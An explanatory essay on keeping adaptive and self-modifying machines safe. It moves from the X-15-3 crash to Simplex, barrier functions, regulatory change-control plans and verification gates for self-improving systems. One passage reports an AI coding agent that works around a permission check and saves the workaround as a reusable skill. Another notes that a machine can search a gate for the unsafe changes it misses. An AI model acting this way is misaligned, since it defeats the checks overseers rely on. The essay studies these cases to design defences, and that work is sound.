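This worked well for years. In 65 flights, only two lasting faults affected the system's performance. It damped the aeroplane's swings during re-entry much earlier than the conventional controller in the other two aircraft did. But the gain was often wrong, and on some flights that was dangerous. Large or rapid stick movements could drive the electronics to their maximum, which hid any fast oscillation on top of the signal. The gain changer then detected no oscillation and raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail surfaces, which could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, fell behind the commands, and their late corrections kept the oscillation going.

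The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so commanding one could leave no control over the other. NASA reports two flights on which the aeroplane briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* gives a timeline of the last flight. The bomber released Adams at 10:30:07. A minute later, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the probe for high-altitude conditions, because management did not require such tests for equipment it considered non-critical to the flight. Warning lights for a computer and the instruments came on. Adams rocked the wings as planned but overdid it, and the nose began to drift right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft.

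By the peak of the flight, at 81 kilometres, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off course. At 10:33:05 Adams switched to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft outside the atmosphere. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, but the evidence indicates he forgot. His main attitude display was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and his movements suggest he read it as if it were in the normal mode. The control room could not see the aircraft's heading. At 10:33:25 the flight controller told him that he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later Adams reported a spin.

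After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down in a steep dive at an altitude of 36 kilometres. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the pilot still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed. As the air thickened, the loads rose past 15 times the force of gravity. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54.

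The controller destroyed the aeroplane but did not start the accident. The official board attributed the drift off course to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues say the accident began with the arcing probe, and they found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams on the way up or in the experimental manoeuvres. They think the flight could very likely have recovered if the control room had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also blame oversights in the design of the displays and controls.

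Dydek and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the X-15. In the simulation, the right tail surface lost 80 per cent of its effect 80 seconds into the flight. With the original controller, the MH-96, the aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off course, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin. With a controller the team designed, it completed the flight. They concluded that all of the programme's flights would have been safe with such a controller, which goes well beyond the evidence. The 80 per cent loss was an assumption, and the simulation did not fully match the real flight. The simulated aircraft never came out of its spin with the MH-96, whereas the real one recovered before the MH-96 shook it apart.

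The later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), more cautiously describes what might have led to the crash. The new design is based on a mathematical analysis of stability and accounts for how far the control surfaces can move. In NASA's account, how fast they could move mattered at least as much.

### The five tests on the X-15-3

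The MH-96 had a clear limit on its adaptation, the oscillation threshold, as well as a minimum and a maximum gain. The gain changer could not alter any of them. These limits still did not protect the X-15-3 well, so putting a limit out of the machine's reach is not enough.

The limit failed because the threshold was meant to mark the edge of instability but did so only while the oscillation reached the circuit that measured it. With the electronics at their maximum, a low reading could mean either that the aeroplane was steady or that it was about to break apart from shaking. Similarly, the highest gain suited the thin air at the top of the flight but was far too high for the dense air below.

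Detection is more complicated. The aircraft began to break up seventeen seconds after the final oscillation started, which left very little time for a pilot in an inverted dive. The earlier trouble left far more time. All the data arriving from the aircraft had become erratic nearly three minutes before Adams reported the spin, and the control room later heard about the warning lights and the lost dampers, but nobody acted on this information.

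The designers had planned the fallback carefully. NASA explains that re-entry without the controller's help was unlikely to succeed, so cutting it off after a fault was not enough. Fixed-gain channels therefore ran permanently alongside the adaptive ones, and were strong enough for an emergency at any point in the flight. But they could not hold the gain down while the adaptive channels were still pushing it up. Someone had to disengage the system, and the rule telling Adams to do so was a written instruction that he had to follow when he already had too much else to do. Barshi and colleagues believe that following it would probably have prevented the oscillation. It is less certain that he could then have landed.

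The designers knew that a sudden large movement of the controls in dense air would destroy the aircraft, and their monitors checked for failed components that could cause one. In the final dive, however, the danger came from working parts: a gain changer, actuators with a limited speed, and a tail that served two purposes. Components can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed, which is why Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases its method on an extended model of accidents.

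### Forbidding and withholding

Every limit on the X-15-3 forbade something the machine could do. Another approach is to build a machine without the forbidden ability. A delivery robot whose arm can attach only one size of wheel cannot give itself bigger ones, so nobody needs to detect the attempt.

The idea of a safety boundary is most developed for machines that could copy themselves, where the fear is that copies with small errors might evolve out of control. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) starts from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted his imagined self-copying machine to be able to evolve. He therefore made it a universal constructor, which could build a wide range of machines from a description. He also preferred the description to be a recipe, or sequence of building steps, rather than a blueprint of the parts and how they fit together.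 An error in an early step of a recipe can change the whole result, while an error in a late step may change only a detail, so evolution has both large and small variations to select from.

Freitas and Merkle argue that a machine that carries a blueprint, and that can copy itself but build little else, should be able to replicate without being able to evolve. They quote the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that making a mechanical replicator evolve would be a separate and difficult goal. Their argument is based on design reasoning and has no experimental support. Most random errors would plausibly break such a machine, but if there are many copies, some could have errors that don't break them.

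*Approaches to limiting self-replication*, a personal note by Sitaker (2016), describes a different design called a "broadcast architecture", in which a central transmitter sends all the robots the instructions for one stage of construction at a time. No robot holds the full program, and replication ends when a person switches the transmitter off. Sitaker also suggests leaving one step to people, such as shovelling in the raw material or fitting a last fuse. A third proposal uses two types of robot that can each build only the other type. Their numbers can grow exponentially only if both construction programs and all the materials are present together.

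Withholding makes several of the tests easier, because the machine has no rule to rewrite and the fallback can be as simple as silence from the transmitter. But the limit can still lose its meaning when the machine changes. A robot that acquires enough memory could record successive broadcasts until it held the whole program. Unlike forbidding bad uses of an ability, withholding the ability also removes its good uses. A robot that depends on a transmitter for its repair instructions can't repair itself where there is no signal, which may be where it most needs to.

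### Fixed does not mean unchangeable

A fixed limit is one the machine cannot change, though people still can. Before the MH-96 first flew on the X-15, engineers lowered both its highest and its lowest gain. The X-15's simpler, low-gain controller had made the tail surfaces resonate in flight, so the MH-96 needed a strong filter to avoid doing the same. The filter introduced unwanted oscillations, and the engineers found an acceptable compromise only with lower gains. In September 1962 they decided to fly without the lower rudder and removed two of the controller's functions, which simulations suggested would do harm in the new configuration. They later reconnected one of the two, flew it several times, found no measurable effect and removed it again. The gain changer could not make any of these changes in flight, but engineers made them routinely on the ground.

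People need to be free to change limits because limits are often wrong. Papaspyros and colleagues, for example, could have set their force threshold too high. The normal range on Ariane 501 would have been harmless if somebody had revised it for the new rocket.

Even if engineers can change a threshold, the machine should not necessarily be free to do so. If the MH-96 had been able to adjust its own threshold, it would have used the same masked signal that was already pushing the gain the wrong way. An engineer on the ground can compare that signal with radar, film and the pilot's report.

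Whether a machine can change a safety limit depends on everything it can do, including what it can get others to do. A robot that cannot write to the circuit that limits its speed may still be able to replace that circuit if it has an arm and a spare board. If a technician approves every change the robot requests without looking, the robot can also change the limit by asking, so the technician has to review each request before approving it.

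## Limits on what the machine does

People can't review every change in a machine that adjusts its own driving many times a second, as a technician could review a request to replace a circuit board. Engineers can instead leave the machine's internal changes unrestricted and limit only its behaviour. A delivery robot may then store any driving rule it finds, as long as a separate component keeps its speed, tilt and position within limits that people have set. In principle, engineers can test that component once and let the driving software change as often as it needs to.

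### The Simplex architecture

The pilot of the X-15-3 had to disengage the adaptive controller himself, whereas the Simplex architecture uses an automatic switch. Lui Sha described the design in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

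Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that is proven to work and a fast one that is too complicated to prove. The fast program may rearrange the list, but only through an interface that doesn't let it add, delete or alter any item. If it finishes in time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person did the fast program's job.

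Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check something easier, which is whether the machine could still recover after carrying the command out. On the delivery robot this would work as follows:

1. The adaptive controller, which nobody has verified, issues a command, for example to speed up.
2. The switch calculates where the robot would then be and how fast it would be going.
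3. If a simple, verified controller could still bring the robot to a safe stop from there, the command goes to the motors.
4. If not, the switch rejects the command and gives the motors to the simple controller, which can do little more than brake in a straight line.

The safety envelope is the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover. The switch has to act while the robot is still inside the envelope, because the simple controller can't prevent a crash once the robot is half a second from a wall. While the robot is well inside the envelope, the switch leaves the adaptive controller in charge, even if it only drives the robot in circles.

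Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the range where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

Engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch, and that the simple part always runs on time and works despite every fault they have assumed. Sha's group proposed building the simple controller directly into a chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it. Adding more backup programs does not replace this work. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, Foo explains that spreading effort over several different versions can raise or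 lower reliability, and that the important thing is a simple core that secures the critical functions.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities normally want evidence that software is safe before it flies, which is hard to provide for a controller that changes in flight. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organization ASTM, describes run-time assurance, a method that supplies part of that evidence by checking the aircraft's behaviour during flight. The method is similar to Simplex but more detailed. The standard is mainly for drones, and its appendices include an adaptive flight controller based on a neural network.

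Here the untrusted part, or "complex function", is anything that has not gone through accepted design checks. Four kinds of trusted component surround it: a checker for incoming sensor data, a safety monitor that watches the behaviour, one or more recovery functions that can take over, and a switch that determines which function's commands get through.

The designer sets an outer limit, which counts as a failure of the whole system if crossed, and an inner limit that triggers a recovery function. The gap between them has to leave enough room for the recovery. Suppose a drone must never go below 30 metres and may descend at 5 metres per second. If the system takes half a second to detect the crossing and switch to recovery, the drone drops 2.5 metres in that time. If it can then slow its descent by 1 metre per second every second, it drops another 12.5 metres before it stops descending. The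 inner limit therefore has to be at 45 metres or higher.

After crossing the inner line, the drone may climb back and return to its normal controller, or it may stay between the lines under the recovery function. If it also crosses the outer line, the system has failed. ASTM also tells designers to avoid a threshold that triggers too many false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between controllers.

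The US Air Force already has an automatic system of this kind on its F-16s to stop them flying into the ground. Here the complex function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system takes over when impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and gives control back when the aircraft is no longer heading for nearby terrain.

The approach suits machines that adapt because manufacturers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But it protects only within a limited range, which ASTM defines as the overlap between the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and those in which a recovery function can deal with it. Designers have to establish both sets of conditions beforehand. An aircraft that loses part of a wing can leave that range even if its speed and height don't change.

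### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches full control of the machine between two controllers. With a control barrier function, the adaptive controller stays in control, and a filter changes its commands only as much as needed to keep the machine safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, defines safety as invariance, meaning that a machine that starts in the set of safe states never leaves it.

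The designer picks a quantity h that depends on the machine's state, such as its position and speed. In safe states h is zero or more, and in all others it is negative. The filter then enforces a condition on how fast h may fall, which in its simplest form is

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate, and at zero h may not fall at all.

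Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a depot wall at 1 metre per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It takes half a second to stop and averages half a metre per second, so it travels 0.25 metres. In general, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration.

The obvious choice for h is the distance to the wall. That doesn't work, because a robot one centimetre from the wall at full speed would have a positive h and no way to avoid a collision. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

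h = distance to the wall − speed² / (2 × maximum braking)

With full braking, this h stays constant, and with no braking it falls at the robot's speed. The table gives the least braking the filter requires at three distances if the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and the designer has set γ to 4 per second.

| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Fastest permitted fall of h (m/s) | Least braking (m/s²) |
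|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

With γ at 1 instead of 4, the robot would already have to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared from half a metre away. The robot is cautious when γ is low and brakes late and hard when it is high.

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the machine can always carry out the command that the condition requires. Taekyung Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, writes that engineers often assume this instead of checking it. He illustrates the mistake with a deliberately empty theorem, which says in effect that a system is safe if a controller exists that keeps it safe. By that reasoning, an object touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light is safe. He calls an h that nobody has checked against the machine's true limits a "candidate", and notes that even a million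 successful trials would not amount to a proof.

Taekyung Kim also warns that some published demonstrations model the robot as if it could stop instantly, in which case a simple distance limit would have been enough. That criticism can't apply to every test of the method, because *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet with a great deal of inertia.

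### The right limit for the wrong body

Suppose damage halves the delivery robot's braking to 1 metre per second squared. From 1 metre per second, it now needs 1 second and 0.5 metres to stop. The formula for h still contains the old value of 2.

At 0.40 metres from the wall, the formula gives h = 0.15, which counts as safe. The correct value is −0.10, and no command can now prevent the collision. If the robot coasts until the formula reaches zero, at 0.25 metres, and then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at about 0.7 metres per second. This happens even though nobody has altered the limit, the sensors are accurate, and the filter has worked as its designers intended.

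A robot's stopping distance can grow even if nothing breaks. A 50-kilogram robot with 100 newtons of braking force decelerates at 2 metres per second squared. If it attaches another 50 kilograms of modules and keeps its old brakes, it decelerates at only 1 metre per second squared. It then needs half a metre to stop, the same as the robot with the damaged brake, although the change was an improvement by the robot's own criteria.

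The central difficulty with limits on behaviour is that they rest on a model of the body, and both damage and repair change the body. A limit on ground speed still means the same speed after a change of wheels, but whether that speed is low enough depends on the brakes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) acknowledge in *RSimplex* that Simplex itself has this problem, because after physical damage the old safety envelope may no longer be valid and the trusted controller may not suit the new body. The part of the system that engineers verified most carefully can therefore fail.

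The survey *Physical AI* (2026) extends this to software updates, which can disrupt a monitor's calibration or make a filter incompatible with the new controller. It recommends testing the updated controller together with its monitor, filter and fallback under the changed conditions. This advice suits manufacturers, but nobody is there to run the tests when a robot has just changed its gait in a collapsed building.

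### Designing for the worst case

The simplest remedy is to put the worst braking anyone expects into the formula from the start. If the designer writes 1 instead of 2, the robot with the damaged brake stops in time.

The safety margin slows the robot even when its brakes are undamaged. At 0.25 metres from a wall, the robot may travel at only about 0.7 metres per second, although its brakes could handle 1, and this limit applies to every approach throughout its working life. The margin also covers only the damage that the designer anticipated. If braking drops to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs a full metre to stop from 1 metre per second, and with no brakes, no distance is enough.

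Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied what happens to these guarantees when the real machine differs from its model. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version that weakens gradually. If the error in the machine's actions is small, the machine stays within its original limit. If the error is larger, the guarantee covers only a wider region, so the machine may cross the limit by a bounded amount. This helps only if the designer left enough room between the limit and the hazard, for example by setting the limit half a metre in front of a wall.

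### Letting the limit adapt

A robot could instead estimate its own braking and update the formula. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how a machine can do something like this without becoming unsafe while it learns. The machine keeps an estimate of the unknown numbers in its model, and the proof requires h to be large enough to absorb the error that remains:

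h − (error in the estimate)² / (2 × adaptation rate) ≥ 0

The machine cannot compute the error because it has no access to the true values, so the designer has to know the largest possible error at the start. A machine that starts closer to the boundary also has to adapt faster. If the largest initial error is 1, the adaptation rate must be at least 2 when h begins at 0.25 and at least 10 when h begins at 0.05.

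The filter also has to be stricter. The ordinary condition lets h fall slowly, but here h must not fall at all when calculated with the current estimate. Taylor and Ames give an example in which the looser condition leads the system out of the safe set. To keep the machine usable, they chose an h that is constant far from the boundary, so the stricter rule affects the machine only near the boundary.

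In a test of the method, a simulated car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The car's initial estimates of the unknown friction values were ten times too high, so it rolled more freely than its model predicted. The filter still kept the required distance.

Friction acts on the car whatever it does, but a weak brake changes how strongly the car responds to a command. The method of Taylor and Ames does not cover that kind of change. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) handle it in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*. Their filter uses the current estimates to predict where a certified backup controller would take the machine, then tightens the limit to allow for errors in those estimates. They prove that the machine stays safe as long as the uncertainty has the form they assume and stays within the bounds they assume.

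Both methods give the machine some influence over its own limit. If the estimate of its brakes is too optimistic, the limit becomes too loose, much as the masked signal on the X-15-3 pushed the gain the wrong way. The robot also learns little about its brakes unless it uses them, and it may not use them until it reaches the wall. A cautious designer could have the robot test its brakes in an open space, let a separate monitor make the estimate, and allow new estimates to tighten the limit but never to loosen it without a person's consent. The robot would then stay slow after repairing its brakes until someone checked the repair.

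### Planning for the fault

The third remedy, which Wang and colleagues applied to Simplex, is to prepare the trusted part of the system for damage. Their monitor continuously compares the machine's motion with the model's prediction. If the mismatch is too large, the switch hands control to the trusted controller, even when the machine is still well inside its envelope. That controller keeps the machine within a known distance of an idealized model, so engineers can calculate the envelope without an exact description of the damaged body.

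The method requires knowing how large the effect of a failure can be and how quickly one failure can follow another. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, which rules out a brake that has lost half its force. One of the examples is a cart that balances a pole, with damaged wheels that add friction.

*Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (Al Lawati and Akhtar, 2026) addresses a more drastic failure, the complete loss of one of a drone's four rotors. With three rotors, the drone can still control its position and height but not which way it faces, so the controller gives up heading and uses the remaining control to keep the drone on its path. If the drone is on the path in a suitable orientation when the rotor fails, it stays exactly on the path, which is stricter than staying within a corridor around it.

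Al Lawati and Akhtar proved this mathematically and checked it in a physics simulator, not on a real drone. They also make the large assumptions that something else detects the failure reliably and that the switch to the three-rotor controller is instantaneous. The robot dog that Li and colleagues trained needed up to half a second to recognize a change in its body. The delivery robot covers half a metre in that time, which is the full distance it needs to stop with the damaged brake.

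According to *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), most methods that keep damaged robots moving treat a fault as either present or absent, or as one of a few prepared types, such as a locked joint. This is another weakness, because brakes and motors often wear out gradually, and a controller designed for a failed brake may not suit one working at 70 per cent of capacity.

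### Trials on robots that retrain themselves

None of those proofs shows how well a monitor works on a robot whose controller keeps changing. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) provide some numbers in *SLowRL*. They first trained a controller for the Unitree Go2 robot dog in simulation, then let it continue learning under different conditions, both in a second simulator and on a real robot. A safety trigger monitored the robot's state. When it predicted a breach, such as too much tilt, a recovery controller took over and returned the robot to a stable stance.

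The team compared ordinary retraining with and without this protection. They also tested a third arrangement, which kept the protection but froze the original controller and trained only a small addition to it. This cut the number of adjustable values by about 99 per cent. The table gives the average number of failures during training over four runs. Failures included falls, collisions and joints pushed past their limits.

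| Training method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, no protection | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full retraining with trigger and recovery | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small addition with trigger and recovery | 0 | 2 |

The trigger and recovery controller roughly halved the failures in trotting and cut them by three quarters in jumping. (The reduction in jumping is based on the table's failure figure of 17.5. The paper's text gives 27, which would make the reduction about 60 per cent.) Most of the remaining failures disappeared only when the team also restricted how much of the controller could change, so the limit on behaviour worked much better together with a limit on change.

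The robot wasn't damaged, there were only four runs, and the team deliberately started from a fragile controller. The recovery controller was itself trained, in simulations with varied weights, friction and pushes. That training makes it more likely to cope with a changed body, but nobody has verified the controller in the way that Sha's design requires.

The timing of the handover from the trusted controller also matters. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) tested a blend of commands from a safe controller and a learning controller. When the safe controller's share fell on a fixed schedule, which cannot account for whether the learning controller is ready, the system frequently broke its limits and could learn little from the data from those failures.

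A robot can also write limits for itself. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent that programs robots made rules from its accidents. After a robot called RB-Y1 swung the rear of its base into a cabinet, the agent checked every later movement against the area the base would sweep. After a Franka arm drove its elbow into a camera, the agent avoided unusual arm postures and kept the arm away from the cameras. Such rules fit the robot's actual body because they come from what it did. But each rule requires a collision first, which may be acceptable with a cabinet but isn't with a child. The rules also aren't fixed, because the same agent writes both the rules and the programs that are supposed to follow them.

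### Harms that h cannot measure

A barrier function depends on quantities such as distance, speed, tilt and force, so no adjustment of its formula can make it detect a harm that doesn't change them. If the delivery robot hands a parcel of medicine to the wrong neighbour, its path, speed and grip are the same as they would have been for the right one, two metres to the left. The robot could also drive correctly down a street while its camera sends pictures of people's living rooms to a stranger, and a limit calculated from its movements would have the same value whether or not the camera was sending.

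Designers can sometimes find a measurable substitute. They can mark fire exits on a map and keep the robot away from them, or require a code before it releases a parcel. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller. The pump can be safe whatever the patient does, because it controls the dose, which is the dangerous quantity. The parcel code is a weaker substitute because the wrong person may have it.

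A neural network can be trained to score how harmful an action is, but that score, used as h, is only what Taekyung Kim calls a candidate. To turn it into a guarantee, someone would have to show how each command changes the score and that there is always a command that keeps it from going negative. The laws of motion provide this for a robot near a wall, but there are no comparable equations for how a picture of a living room becomes an invasion of privacy.

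A trusted controller also can't undo every action. For the robot near the wall, the switch to that controller can wait until just before the robot reaches its stopping distance. But no controller can bring back a picture once the robot has sent it, so a safeguard has to block the picture before it leaves or keep the robot from gaining the ability to send it.

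## Limits on what the machine may change

The surest way to stop the delivery robot from sending pictures of people's living rooms to a stranger is to keep it from gaining that ability. Its designers could bar the repair routine from installing software that uses the network, or from editing the list of addresses the robot may contact. These limits on change need no formula for privacy, because they apply to the robot's software rather than to the harm itself. But someone has to work out beforehand which parts of the robot could lead to the harm.

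"The robot may not change its safety software" is too vague to enforce. A usable limit on change settles which components are open to change, how far each may move, what evidence a change needs, who approves it and how to undo it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend four controls that cover the same ground: boundaries on modification, a gate that tests each change before it takes effect, approval by someone other than the proposer, and records that make recovery possible. For the delivery robot, the result might look like this:

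| Part of the limit | Rule for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Which components | It may change its driving rules and steering corrections, but not the speed circuit, the tests or its own permissions |
| How far | Cornering speed stays within 10 per cent of the factory value |
| On what evidence | A new driving rule passes 200 simulated routes and 20 slow laps of the depot yard |
| By whose approval | Small corrections take effect automatically, and a technician approves new driving rules |
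| How to undo it | The robot keeps the last approved version and a record of what it built on each change |

How far the machine can change a setting depends on where the limit is measured from. If the rule allowed each change to raise the cornering speed by 2 per cent over the previous version, 35 changes would double it. Measuring from the factory value instead limits the total increase.

Gong and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that writes software. It finds a workaround for a permission check, and the workaround earns a high score because it gets the task done. The damage is limited to that task unless the agent stores the workaround as a reusable skill. Later tasks will then use it too, and a new model trained on the agent's work may learn it. A boundary would let the agent propose skills but not edit the security tests or widen its own permissions. It would also restrict which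 experiences the agent may learn from, based on their source.

Testing and approval are separate steps. Passing the tests is evidence for a decision, but the decision belongs to someone who did not propose the change. A second AI model is not automatically independent, since two checkers can have the same blind spots. When a change affects the tests or the approval procedure, the authority to approve it must rest with someone or something the change cannot affect.

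Undoing a change can be harder than making it, because later changes may depend on it. Suppose the robot learns a shortcut across a car park and then sets its delivery times by it. If a technician deletes only the shortcut, the robot has to hurry along the old route to meet the new times. A record of which changes depend on others would reveal the problem. Gong and colleagues also want tests for whether the fault comes back once the machine starts adapting again, and they point out that restoring a machine's software does not undo harm the machine has already caused. They drew these controls from a review of other research and did not test them as a system.

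### Changes approved in advance

Regulators already use written limits of this kind. The FDA (2024), the US medical device regulator, recommends that makers of devices with AI software submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell a device. The agency announced the final guidance in December 2024, though the National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

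A plan for a hypothetical heart monitor could have three parts. The first states that the manufacturer will retrain the alarm software on recordings from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, without changing which heart problems it detects. The second requires that, on recordings not used in training, the new version catch at least 95 per cent of real emergencies, miss no more of them than the old version did, and raise fewer false alarms. The third weighs the benefit of fewer false alarms against the risk that the new version misses an emergency in a group of patients who are rare in the recordings.

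Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it specifies without asking again, as long as it follows the plan, according to Mondaq. Teaching the monitor to detect a new disease would fall outside this plan and need separate authorization if the FDA requires it for such a change. The final guidance also has a section on version control, which matters when a hospital needs to know which version missed an emergency.

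The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) takes a similar approach. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that has passed its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) needs a new one after any "substantial modification". The article makes separate provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. Under a recital, automatic changes in how such a system carries out its functions should not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

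The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and the EU Machinery Regulation in July 2026. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties begin in stages.

Both schemes only work for changes the manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on more recordings, so they can't cover recovery from whatever breaks. The way around this is to assess a set of possible changes and let the machine choose from them later. Cully and colleagues computed such a set for their six-legged robot, a map of 13,000 gaits that the robot cannot go outside. An assessor could examine the map before the robot goes on sale. But the map describes an intact robot, so the assessor would still have to find out how the robot moves when it uses those gaits with broken legs.

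### How small error rates add up

When nobody can list the changes in advance, the gate has to judge each one as it comes, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of unsafe proposals. If its errors are independent of each other, the chance that it accepts at least one is

chance = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of unsafe proposals)

If the gate has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting each unsafe proposal, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 10 per cent for 100 unsafe proposals, about 63 per cent for 1,000, and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. To keep that chance at 1 per cent over 1,000 unsafe proposals, it could accept only about one in 100,000.

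Only unsafe proposals count towards these totals, so the time needed to reach them depends partly on how often the machine proposes changes. If one proposal in 50 is unsafe, it takes about 50,000 proposals to produce 1,000 unsafe ones. That would take 137 years for a robot that proposes one change a day, but five weeks for a program that proposes one a minute.

The risk of accepting a bad change may be lower or higher than the assumption of independence implies. If the gate always gives the same answer to the same proposal, resubmitting a rejected change won't get it accepted. But a machine that varies its rejected proposals until one passes is searching for bad changes the gate fails to catch, even if nobody intended it to.

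The way a machine chooses among its proposals can raise the risk before the gate checks any of them. Gong and colleagues compare two equally common proposals, one of which leads to harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Choosing at random would give an average risk of 20 per cent. If the selection rule always picks the second, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, the risk is 30 per cent. Measuring this effect requires keeping and testing the rejected proposals too, which is easy to neglect.

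Changes that are safe one at a time can also be dangerous together. A delivery robot may safely corner faster or carry its parcels higher up, yet tip over if it does both. Gong and colleagues list the safety of combined changes as an open problem. A gate that tests only the latest change against the robot's previous version might catch this case, but only if its tests include a sharp corner with a full load.

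### Why a stricter gate may not be enough

A designer could make the gate stricter over time. If it accepts 0.1 per cent of unsafe proposals at the first step, a quarter of that first rate at the second, a ninth of it at the third and so on, the rates add up to about 0.16 per cent, however long the machine runs. But a stricter gate usually rejects more good changes too.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, states this trade-off as two conditions. The gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change, added up over all steps, must stay finite. The same total for safe changes must grow without limit, because otherwise the machine eventually stops improving. Scrivens argues that a gate based on a classifier generally cannot meet both conditions.

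A classifier here is a program that reduces each proposed change to a few features and sorts it into "safe" or "unsafe". The argument assumes that the two kinds overlap, so that any combination of features found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. Every region of features that the classifier accepts then lets through some unsafe changes, and the only way to accept none of them is to accept nothing. For less extreme settings, Scrivens uses a standard inequality:

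share of safe changes accepted ≤ C × (share of unsafe changes accepted)^β

C and β are constants that depend on the overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. If the share of unsafe changes falls like 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, such as 1/n², a suitable β makes the sum of the right-hand side finite, so the total for safe changes is finite too.

In Scrivens's example, each change receives a score. The scores of safe and unsafe changes form bell curves of the same width, but safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. The gate spreads a total risk budget of 1 evenly over the steps.

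| Steps | Share of unsafe changes the gate may accept | Share of safe changes it then accepts | Total over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

The last column is the average number of safe changes the best possible classifier would accept if every proposal were safe. Increasing the number of steps a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, less than triples that number. A checker that accepted half of all safe changes and no unsafe ones would accept 500,000 changes in a million steps.

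A risk budget of 1 is not strict, because if all million proposals were unsafe, the gate would have a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one, the same as in the earlier example with 1,000. With a budget of 0.01, the formula gives a total of about 2 instead of 87.

### The verifier and its small circle

The checker that escapes the limit is a sound verifier, meaning that it accepts a change only if it can prove the result safe. Scrivens's version starts from one controller that somebody has already verified. Suppose the delivery robot's controller keeps it at least half a metre from every obstacle on a set of routes, and suppose that altering the controller's settings by one unit shifts the robot's path by at most 10 metres. Any alteration smaller than 0.05 units then shifts the path by less than half a metre, so the robot cannot hit anything on those routes. In general,

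permitted distance from the verified controller = safety margin / greatest effect of a change

The verifier only has to measure how far the proposed settings are from the verified ones, without running the robot. It won't wrongly accept any settings as long as both numbers on the right are correct.

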